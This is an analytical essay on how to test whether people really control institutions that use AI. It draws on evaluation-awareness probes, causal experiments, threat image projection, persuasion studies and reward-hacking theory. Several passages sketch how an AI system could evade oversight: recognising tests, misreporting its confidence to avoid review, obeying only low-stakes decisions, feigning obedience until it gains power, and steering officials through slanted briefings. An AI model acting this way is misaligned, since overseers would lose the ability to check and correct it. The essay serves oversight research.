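Heidari and colleagues looked for a signal of evaluation awareness in six openly available models. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or to an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in internal activity. They used this average to score new prompts from real conversations and from a test of honesty. At the best layer of every model, the score correctly distinguished a random conversation prompt from a random test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing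 would give 50. The score may partly reflect style, since test questions read differently from casual chat.

At least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses to the honesty test contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the internal score barely predicted which responses contained one. When Heidari and colleagues strengthened the test signal, most of the models they tried mentioned testing more often, so the signal can influence what a model writes. They did not measure whether it also changes how honestly a model behaves. At high strengths the intervention damaged the output, and one model returned empty responses.

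Counting a model's remarks about testing is therefore a poor substitute for examining its internals. The count can also overstate how often a model recognises tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings, says that Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Opus 4.6, but mainly because it refused more often and phrased its refusals differently. Written reasoning may also become less informative as models need less of it. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model.

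Internal readings are still too uncertain to certify that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests. A reading can miss awareness that takes an unfamiliar form, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Goodhart's law also applies, because training a model until the readings show no awareness might remove only the awareness that the instrument detects. Developers can reduce this risk by using some instruments only for checks and not for training.

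## Experiments on whether human decisions change outcomes

Even a perfect reading of an AI model's internal states would not show whether people control the institution that uses it. Institutions usually offer paperwork as evidence of human control, such as a responsible person's signature on every decision. At the American health insurer Cigna, those signatures proved to be very weak evidence.

Many US states require a health insurer to have a company doctor review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX had flagged the claims because the treatment was not on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. Former employees said the doctors rejected these claims in batches without opening a file. Cigna also sent its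 doctors monthly scorecards showing how fast they worked.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details.

One of the denials was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. Cigna rejected his first appeal and paid only after an outside doctor found that the test had been necessary. Cigna expected 5 per cent of patients to appeal PXDX denials. In its Medicare Advantage plans, where patients must get some treatments approved in advance, about 80 per cent of appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica's later report on a congressional inquiry. If PXDX appeals succeeded at the same rate, they would reverse 4 per cent of the denials.

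### Why approval counts are not enough

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 loans and a bank officer approves 980 of them. The approval count would be the same if she read them all and found 20 bad ones, if she read none and rejected 20 at random to look careful, or if she read them all but the system selected which loans to pay out regardless of what she entered.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, cites a study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time. This agreement rate does not show how far the judges deferred to the tool, because they would have made some of the same decisions without it.

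To measure control, a researcher has to change the human decision from outside, for reasons unrelated to the case, and see how the outcome changes. The effect of the decision is

*B* = P(outcome if the decision is set to yes) − P(outcome if it is set to no).

*B* can differ greatly from what an observer sees in the records. Suppose the bank's system has learned to predict the officer's decisions so well that, without reading them, it pays 95 per cent of the loans she approves and 5 per cent of those she rejects. The observer sees a 90-point difference. But if somebody replaced her decisions with coin tosses, the system would pay the same loans, so *B* is zero.

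Control also requires the officer's decision to depend on the case. Let *A* be her approval rate for good proposals minus her approval rate for bad ones. If a proposal's quality can affect the outcome only through her decision, the total effect of quality on the outcome is *A* × *B*.

| Situation | *A* | *B* | *A* × *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer, system obeys | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Careful officer, system ignores her | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
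| Officer approves everything, system obeys | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

Cigna's case seems closest to the last row. A doctor who refused to sign might well have got a claim paid, but 1.2 seconds is too short to consider a patient's history.

### Telling legislators what voters think

Political scientists have run experiments of this kind on elected institutions. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in summer 2008. They then gave a randomly chosen half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

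Legislators were randomly chosen to receive the results, so differences in party or district can't easily explain the gap. But the experiment changed only what legislators knew about public opinion, so the gap measures the effect of new information, not how well legislators normally follow voters. If anything, a large effect suggests that legislators had been unaware of much of what voters wanted.

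Changing votes does not necessarily change laws, either. One bill from that session, a tax rebate, passed the state's House by 51 votes to 16, according to Vote Smart (2008). At least 18 supporters would have had to switch sides to defeat it.

Legislators also talk to each other, so those who received the results may have passed them on to the comparison group. The measured gap would then be smaller than the true effect. In *Information Spillovers*, Coppock (2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that the total effect was about twice as large as the original estimate. In 2016 he corrected a coding error that had made all legislators equally close in ideology. After the correction, there was too little evidence to say whether the information had spread.

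### Close elections

Very close elections come near to assigning winners at random. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, reasoned that luck, such as who happens to turn out on the day, largely decides these races, so districts that a Democrat barely won should resemble districts that a Democrat barely lost. They compared the two groups in 915 US House races between 1946 and 1995 in which the Democrat received between 48 and 52 per cent of the vote.

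One study measured how representatives voted using a score from 0 to 100 that a liberal campaign group bases on about 20 major votes in each Congress. In the term after a close race, representatives from districts that a Democrat had barely won scored 47.6 points higher than those from districts that a Republican had barely won. So a small number of voters could greatly change how their district's representative voted.

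Lee and colleagues also wanted to know whether voters influence what politicians do once in office. A party that barely wins a seat is 48 percentage points more likely to win it next time than if it had barely lost. If politicians adapt to the strength of their support, representatives of both parties should be more liberal where Democrats have this advantage. The score after the next election should then differ by more than the change in who wins can explain. That change alone accounts for

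0.48 × 47.6 ≈ 22.8 points.

The actual difference was 21.2 points, none of which is left to be explained by politicians adapting their positions. Voters chose between two politicians with fixed positions and did not move either towards the centre. A later reanalysis with newer methods reached the same result, according to FORRT's entry on *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*.

Lee and colleagues point out that voters may influence candidates' positions earlier, for example in primary elections, and that the result does not mean representatives ignore their districts. But the result does separate the power to replace a representative from the power to steer one, which are easy to confuse. People could likewise be able to replace an AI system without being able to steer it.

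Institutions that use AI also have cut-offs. Suppose a system sends a claim to a human reviewer whenever its confidence is below 80 per cent. Claims at 79 and 81 per cent should be nearly identical, so a difference in their outcomes would show the effect of the review. This comparison works for elections because candidates cannot fine-tune their vote share, but an AI system that calculates its own confidence could report 81 per cent to avoid a review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, likewise argues that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

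### False weapons in airport X-rays

Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that a screener who never looks at the screen could go unnoticed for years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing baggage scanners that randomly display fake weapons and record whether the screener reacts. Many airports now use this method, known as threat image projection. The machine adds an X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report it, the machine shows that the weapon was fake and displays the bag again without it.

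This measures *A*, the extent to which a person's decision depends on what is in front of them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million false images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The machines added a false image to 2.9 per cent of bags. To check whether the screeners' scores were valid, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security.

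Screeners found the item in 79 per cent of the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of finding it, which corresponds to a rise from 79 to about 85 per cent. Scores on the false images therefore help distinguish attentive screeners from inattentive ones.

Comparing screeners fairly takes many images. In the first half-year, each screener had to see about 93 before differences in their scores reflected real differences more than luck (a reliability of 0.7, a common statistical standard). By the last half-year, the number had risen to 189 because most screeners were finding nearly all the images. They may have become better at the job or seen the same images too often.

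Screeners also found false weapons more often than real ones. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic, so some screeners presumably recognised the test, much as the software in Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests. The method is better for comparing screeners than for estimating how many real weapons get through.

A regulator could have used the same method at Cigna by secretly adding 100 invented claims that PXDX would flag but whose files plainly justified the treatment. A doctor who never opened a file would have denied all 100.

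### Whose preferences does American policy follow?

Without an experiment, it can be almost impossible to tell who has influence. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected opinion polls on 1,779 proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002 and checked which became law within four years. He and Benjamin Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy, while affluent Americans have a good deal. Bashir (2015) stresses in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* that this is a causal claim, because the two groups mostly want the same things.

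Across the policies, support among middle-income Americans correlates at 0.94 with support among those at the 90th income percentile. If the government followed only the affluent, middle-income people would still usually get what they wanted. *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens, 2015) describes how ordinary citizens often benefit from such policies by coincidence, without having caused them. Similarly, the loan officer's decisions could match the outcomes without affecting them, because the system predicted those decisions but never read them.

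Gilens tried to separate the influence of the affluent and the poor by looking only at policies on which their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this creates a statistical illusion. At any given level of support, policies that the affluent like more than the poor do are more likely to pass, for reasons nobody has established. Among the selected policies, those with high support among the poor are more often ones the affluent like less, so this difference in passage rates hides the link between the poor's support and what passes, and exaggerates the link for the affluent.

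Enns decided who had influence over a set of simulated policies, then analysed the policies as if he did not know. The table shows how strongly each group's support appears to predict whether a policy passes.

| Policies analysed | Method | Poorer group (10th percentile) | Affluent group (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Gilens's | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Simulated, equal influence | Gilens's | −0.01 | 0.49 |
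| Simulated, equal influence | Corrected | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Simulated, only the affluent have influence | Corrected | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Simulated, only the poorer group has influence | Corrected | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Gilens's method finds that the poor have no influence even when they have as much as the rich. The corrected method avoids this error, but its results are almost identical whichever group has the influence, so the data can neither support nor refute Gilens's conclusion.

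In *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since the rich could still have far more influence than everyone else. Enns agreed that influence probably rises steeply towards the very top. But a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, roughly the pay of two schoolteachers in parts of California, so Gilens's data can't show how much influence billionaires have.

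Researchers also dispute how much is at stake. *Reconsidering the Middle* (Enns, 2015) estimates that giving middle-income Americans the same success rate as the affluent on policies the affluent strongly favoured would have changed only about 20 outcomes, or 1.1 per cent of the total.

### Experiments with people who oversee AI

Most experiments on AI oversight vary the AI's advice and measure what people decide. In one laboratory study that *Man and machine* reviews, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, people who saw the advice predicted better than those who did not, but still worse than the algorithm alone. This last result could tempt an institution to ignore its reviewers, because its predictions might be more accurate without them.

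*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an incorrect answer from an AI system. It also describes judges in Kentucky who changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back toward their old habits. An experiment lasting one afternoon would miss that reversal. It recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong and making sure that overriding the system doesn't hurt their careers. Cigna's scorecards tracked speed, which would have discouraged reviewers from overriding the system.

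*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI system that is usually right, and finds that helping them is difficult. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how software developers supervise AI agents, and criticizes most research on oversight for being either theoretical or based on artificial checking tasks. None of these studies changed people's decisions at random and followed the effects through a working institution.

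*ReplayRCA* (2026) comes closest in method, although its supervisor is another AI model. An AI agent does simulated office work, and the supervisor sees each irreversible action before the agent takes it. The supervisor may replace one of these actions per run, and the agent then continues on its own. Replaying a run with and without the change shows the intervention's effect, including whether it caused a failure in work that would have succeeded.

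A person could take the supervisor's place. An institution could also replay its past cases in a simulated copy of its software, with the human decision reversed. This would be cheap and harm nobody. But the copy would leave out the customers, courts and other officials who respond to a real decision, and the AI system might detect the simulation.

### A test for an institution that uses AI

Suppose a city uses an AI system to manage street light repairs. Officials decide whether each request goes ahead this month or waits, and the system then schedules crews and orders parts. The city says its officials are in control.

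To test whether the officials' decisions change outcomes, an auditor could have two officials decide each request separately. When they disagree, a random draw hidden from the system determines whose decision and reasons are entered. Both decisions are genuine, so nothing marks the case as a test. After a month, an inspector who doesn't know the result of the draw checks whether the light works. This method is better than randomly reversing some of the officials' decisions, because the system might detect that a reversed decision did not match the official's written reasons, and some residents would have to wait because of a decision that no official had made.

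The number of cases the auditor needs depends on how small an effect they want to detect. If the repair rates in the two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (80 per cent power). With repair rates of 55 and 45 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 cases in each group.

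| Difference in repair rates | Rates compared | Cases needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 50.5% and 49.5% | 39,200 |
| 5 points | 52.5% and 47.5% | 1,565 |
| 10 points | 55% and 45% | 390 |
| 20 points | 60% and 40% | 95 |
| 40 points | 70% and 30% | 21 |

If the officials disagree on one request in ten, the auditor needs 7,800 requests to get 780 disagreements. A large city could collect that many requests fairly quickly.

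A difference can be detectable but too small to show that officials control repairs. If a yes from the official raises the chance of a repair only from 45 to 55 per cent, the officials have some influence but hardly control the outcome. The auditor should therefore set a minimum difference in advance, such as 75 percentage points, which leaves room for missing parts and other legitimate obstacles. If crews repaired 355 of the 390 lights that got a yes and 39 of the 390 that got a no, the difference would be 81 points, with a margin of error of about 4.

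This measures *B*, the effect of the decision. To measure *A*, the auditor could plant some requests that any attentive official would reject, such as one to repair a light on a street that has none. If officials approved any of these, the auditor would withdraw them before a crew set out, just as the airport scanner removes its false weapon.

As long as the system can't tell which decisions are in the sample, it can pass only by obeying all of them.

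### What the test could miss

The city's system could obey officials about street lights but override them about the police budget. Suppose it overrides people only on the most important decisions, which are one in 10,000. A random sample of 780 decisions would have a 7.5 per cent chance of including at least one of these, and a sample limited to low-stakes decisions would include none. Obedience on minor decisions is therefore weak evidence of obedience on major ones, and a system that expected to be tested on minor decisions would have good reason to obey on those.

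Large decisions can rarely be randomised. No city would set its police budget at random, and a city that made ten major decisions a year would need 78 years to reach 780 decisions. Close votes can partly substitute for randomisation. Lee and colleagues had enough cases because they combined hundreds of districts over half a century. If 400 cities used the same AI system and each decided two major questions a year by one vote, a regulator could collect 800 cases in a year. The regulator would have to assume that the system had not influenced which side narrowly won. That assumption is harder to believe if the system briefs the councillors.

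Planted errors and altered decisions can also do harm. A false entry in a medical record could reach a patient, whereas a false weapon on a baggage screener's display disappears. An insurer could reduce the danger by only changing denials to approvals. It could approve a random sample of denied claims and check whether the patients get paid, so no patient would lose treatment or money because of the test. At $300 a claim, 390 such approvals would cost $117,000. Planting errors can also change how people work. Buser and colleagues warn that when the scanner reports no false weapon, a screener may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Reviewers who expect planted errors may start rejecting sound proposals, so the auditor should count those rejections too.

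The hardest problem may be that institutions can later compensate for officials' decisions. Suppose the city's system repairs 500 lights a month, whatever the officials decide. Each time an official's yes adds a light to the list, the system postpones another. Comparing individual lights would still show a difference of around 81 points, although the officials together had no effect on how many lights the city repaired. As with legislators who share information, a decision about one case affects others.

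To detect this, the auditor would have to randomise whole districts or months. Officials would approve more requests than usual in some of them, and the auditor would compare total repairs there with total repairs in the others. A district then counts as roughly one case, however many lights it has, so the test takes much longer. Inspectors would also have to return after the first month, because a system could repair a light in March and switch it off in June to save electricity.

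Even a test that covered all this would take the officials' decisions as given, so its result would be the same if the system had persuaded them to adopt its goals.

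## Which signs of human control stay costly to fake

Signatures, credentials and experiments are all ways to check for human control over particular decisions. People have also had a cruder check on institutions, which could not run without them. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this dependence on people may have done more than elections to make states serve their citizens.

### Why institutions have needed people

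States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and they can enforce few laws unless most people comply willingly. A government that wants a skilled workforce and a motivated army has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. "Rentier states", which live mainly off oil or similar income, depend less on their citizens and are less accountable to them.

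*Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that AI will push other states in the same direction. If AI systems do most of the work, generate most of the tax revenue and run the security forces, elections may continue, but a government loses little by ignoring voters. People who lose their wages also lose most of their influence as customers. Governments could tax AI firms and distribute the money, but citizens would then depend on the state more than it depends on them.

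The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that somebody will still own the capital. Owners would receive the income that AI generates, and AI could invest it for them. A few owners and officials would then probably hold enormous power, rather than everyone becoming powerless. They could also ask AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, unless the AI was misaligned (pursuing goals its owners did not intend). The post guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering everybody is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

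Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In practice, people who see their position getting worse organise and fight back.

The first objection gives people without capital little reassurance, and legal ownership does not guarantee control. The British tax office still collects revenue in the King's name, but the King does not decide how to spend it. However, British monarchs lost that power partly through war and revolution, which fits Jedlička's expectation of open conflict better than it fits a decline that nobody notices.

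### Dependence as a signal

If institutions served people because they depended on them, then an institution that still depends on people gives some evidence that it serves them. Suppose public trust is worth 50 to a company, and the company earns it by keeping people who could quit in essential jobs, giving up 30 in savings from automation. A company that treats these workers well comes out 20 ahead, while one that neglects them loses another 40 when they quit and ends up 20 behind. As in Spence's model, the signal separates the two kinds of company because it costs the neglectful one more. This works whenever trust is worth between 30 and 70.

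Better AI makes this signal more expensive for honest companies too. If forgone savings rise from 30 to 100, trust must be worth at least 100 before any company keeps people in essential jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts similar pressure, with firms that keep close human oversight falling behind those that don't. A government could raise the value of the signal, for example by licensing only companies whose staff can halt them, but companies in other countries might not face the same rule.

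A company could also fake dependence on its workers by hiding spare automated capacity. If it then lost only 2 in a walkout instead of 40, it would come out 18 ahead by neglecting people. Inspectors would have to look for the spare machines, because watching output during a strike might not reveal them. The company could leave them switched off and accept the loss.

### What the other signs would cost a faker

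Signed approvals are the cheapest to fake. At $120 an hour, a signature that takes 1.2 seconds, as at Cigna, costs four cents.

Physical presence costs more. Keeping one chair occupied day and night takes about five full-time staff, or $500,000 a year if each costs $100,000. A large institution could easily afford that, and paying people to be present doesn't ensure that they exercise judgement.

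Human control is harder to fake when it is tested with randomised interventions, because the system has to obey every decision it cannot tell apart from a test. If the system gained $1,000 each time it overrode officials, obeying them in 100,000 such cases would cost it $100 million. But the decisions worth most to the system are probably the few large ones that nobody can randomise.

When an institution obeys a person's refusal even though it loses a lot by doing so, that can be evidence of human control over those large decisions. Suppose an AI system at a chemical company wants to restart a reactor, a safety engineer says no, and the company loses $10 million while the reactor is idle. A company that cares about safety gets some value for that money, because the engineer may have prevented an accident, but a company that only wants to look controllable gets only the appearance.

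An engineer's refusal to allow a restart is evidence of human control only if it causes a real loss, because a system could propose a restart that did not serve its goals and then accept the refusal. Outsiders would need to verify the lost production and check later that the engineer still had a job. A record without refusals reveals little, since staff may have agreed with every proposal or been afraid to object.

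A patient faker can treat obedience as an investment. If it obeys *n* refusals that cost *L* each, and then has a probability *q* of reaching a position where disobedience gains it *G*, pretending pays when

*qG* > *nL*.

With 50 refusals at $10 million each and an even chance of reaching that position, pretending pays if the final gain exceeds $1 billion.

### Steering the person who decides

All these signs show human control only if people's decisions are their own. If a system shapes what an engineer believes or wants, she can still read the file, make a decision and see the company carry it out. Randomised tests will correctly show that her decisions cause the outcomes. If the system has convinced her that the reactor is safe, she does not refuse, and staff who share the system's goals have no reason to walk out.

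Large experiments have measured how much a single conversation with AI can change what people think and do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world champion debaters and professional canvassers. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. The table gives effects relative to people who had no persuasive conversation.

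| What the persuader tried to change | Effect of AI | Effect of human persuaders | What remained of AI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political views, 100-point scale (2025) | 9.4 points on average | – | 36–42% after a month, for one model |
| Policy views, 100-point scale (2026) | 12.9 points | 7.3 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Donation from a £1 bonus (2026) | 21.3p | 6.6p | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
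| Signing a real petition (2026) | 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two studies | – | – |

AI beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. None of the 275 people who argued on policy in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as AI's. Among participants who began by opposing a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

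AI seems to persuade mainly by making many factual claims. In the comparison with debaters, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The claims did not have to be true, and participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims. In the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive combinations of model and method made false claims about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent on average.

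Checking facts would therefore help, but not enough. David Rand, an author of the 2025 study, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". Warning people may not help. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether AI could talk people out of conspiracy theories, and telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites research in which biased writing assistants changed both what people wrote and what they believed, often without their awareness.

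### What the persuasion experiments leave open

Some experiments found smaller effects. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that a chatbot moved support for the candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100 in an experiment before the 2024 US presidential election. All the experiments summarised in the table used volunteers in paid surveys, who gave a chatbot more attention than most people would give a political message. Signing a petition takes little effort, and the conversations that changed people's views most were not the ones that led the most people to sign. None of the studies tested an official deciding a matter in her own field, with colleagues to consult and a career at stake.

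They also did not test years of daily contact. The effects of one conversation mostly fade, but that is little protection if the system briefs an official just before each decision. Suppose each of nine council members has a 40 per cent chance of voting for a proposal, and a briefing raises this to 53 per cent. If they vote independently, this small change in each member raises the chance of a majority in favour from 27 to 57 per cent.

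An auditor could test whether a system steers officials through its briefings by randomly assigning each official a briefing from either the system or an independent adviser with the same files. Comparing officials who receive the system's briefing with officials who receive none would not be enough, because a good briefing should also change some minds. If 70 per cent of officials approve after reading the system's briefing and 40 per cent after reading an adviser's, the auditor would have reason to check the system's briefings for slanted or missing information.

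This comparison requires an independent adviser and officials whose views the system has not already shaped. After ten years of universal AI advice, neither may exist. An official might then want something she would never have wanted without that advice, and nobody could observe what she would have wanted instead. Returning to her old opinions would not necessarily restore her control, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

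Briefings take almost no effort to produce, and officials want them anyway. Steering officials through briefings is therefore easy as well as hard to detect, which makes it the most serious threat to every sign of human control discussed here.

### The case that no signal will hold

A mathematical result supports the pessimists. In AI research, a proxy is a measurable stand-in for the true goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected value of the true goal. They consider all stochastic policies (rules for choosing actions, possibly at random) and conclude that a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true goal is constant, or if the two are equivalent. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes an equivalent proxy as one that matches the true goal "up to scaling".

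Suppose a city can be run in three ways, and an index of human control ranks them in the right order but scores the middle one too high.

| Way of running the city | True human control | Index |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 75 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| C with 60% probability, otherwise A | 60 | 60 |

Switching from the random mixture to B raises the index from 60 to 75 but lowers true control from 60 to 50. Only an index that rises in exact proportion to true control rules out every such switch. Adding more indicators does not solve the problem if the city combines them into a weighted total, because the total is still a single proxy.

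The result proves that a harmful switch exists, but it doesn't show that anyone will find it or that it will do much harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" because one small reversal is enough to make a proxy hackable. Pessimists, though, expect a capable optimiser to find the reversals that people miss.

Costly signals also weaken when the sender expects to become much more powerful. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They describe a "power shift problem", in which a government with aggressive intentions could act with restraint until it had an overwhelming advantage and then break its promises. Penalties that look large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far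 richer, and a bad reputation matters less to a country that no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

In the example of the patient faker, 50 obeyed refusals cost $500 million. If the eventual prize were control of an economy worth $1 trillion, pretending would pay even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. No company could afford enough refusals to make pretending unprofitable.

Patell and Guest add that a sender's intentions can change, especially once power is within reach, so a signal that was true when sent may later become false. This applies particularly to an institution that replaces its AI model every few months, because its record of obedience comes partly from models it no longer uses.

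### The case that faking everything is too hard

Real optimisers choose from a limited set of policies. If the city can choose only A, B or C, without mixing them, a higher index always means more human control. Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies. A regulator could therefore limit what a system may do instead of searching for a perfect measure. This works only while the system cannot add options.

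Persuasion seems to have limits too. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimate that training a model with ten times as much computation would add only about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Training aimed at persuasion could add more, but even the strongest combination they studied had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, which is far from control over what people think.

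A faker also has to produce several signals at once. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends measures that constrain each other, so that improving one score dishonestly tends to damage another. Each extra independent check makes it less likely that a fake passes them all. Several signals together are therefore strong evidence against forged records or hidden machines, but much weaker evidence against steering, because one successful effort to shape people's beliefs could produce sincere signatures, attentive staff and willing workers all at once.

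Optimists can answer that checking is often easier than faking, as with mathematical proofs. An official does not have to out-argue an AI system if a second AI can point out what the first one's briefing left out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* relies on such advisers but also describes how they might fail. In that scenario, most people come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the loss of control, so truthful advisers protect only the minority who still choose them.

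The receiver of a signal may not need certainty. Patell and Guest argue that reassurance is easier when rivals doubt that the United States could gain a decisive advantage, or would want to exploit it. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make the feared behaviour difficult or impossible whatever the sender later wanted. For an institution, the equivalent would be a real dependence on people that could not be ended quickly, such as machinery that will not run without them. This dependence would hold even if the institution's intentions changed, unless someone persuaded those people to give up their role.

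### Evidence that would divide the two sides

The sides disagree most about whether small influences add up. An experiment could randomly assign officials to different AI advisers for a year, then measure their decisions after a month without AI. If their decisions had shifted towards their advisers' goals and stayed there, the pessimists' case would be much stronger. If the shift disappeared within the month, regular breaks from AI might be enough protection.

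Another dispute is whether AI checkers would fail independently. Researchers could give slanted briefings to checkers from several developers and count how many get past all of them. If three checkers each missed 20 per cent of the briefings, all three would miss the same briefing only 0.8 per cent of the time with independent errors, but up to 20 per cent of the time with shared blind spots. The briefings would have to come from the most persuasive models available, because weaker models might leave clues that stronger models avoid.

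Markets and politics partly determine whether dependence on people can survive competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* would gain support if companies whose staff can halt operations steadily lost business to companies without such staff. Laws, strikes or boycotts that reversed this trend would support Jedlička.

The hardest disagreement to settle is whether obedience in small matters predicts obedience in large ones. Auditors could plot how often an institution obeys refusals against what each refusal costs it. If it obeys 99 per cent of refusals that cost $10,000 but only 80 per cent of those that cost $10 million, people have reason to worry that it will disobey more often when the stakes are larger. If the rate stays at 99 per cent at every cost, the institution may be honest, or it may be waiting to disobey until it has more to gain.
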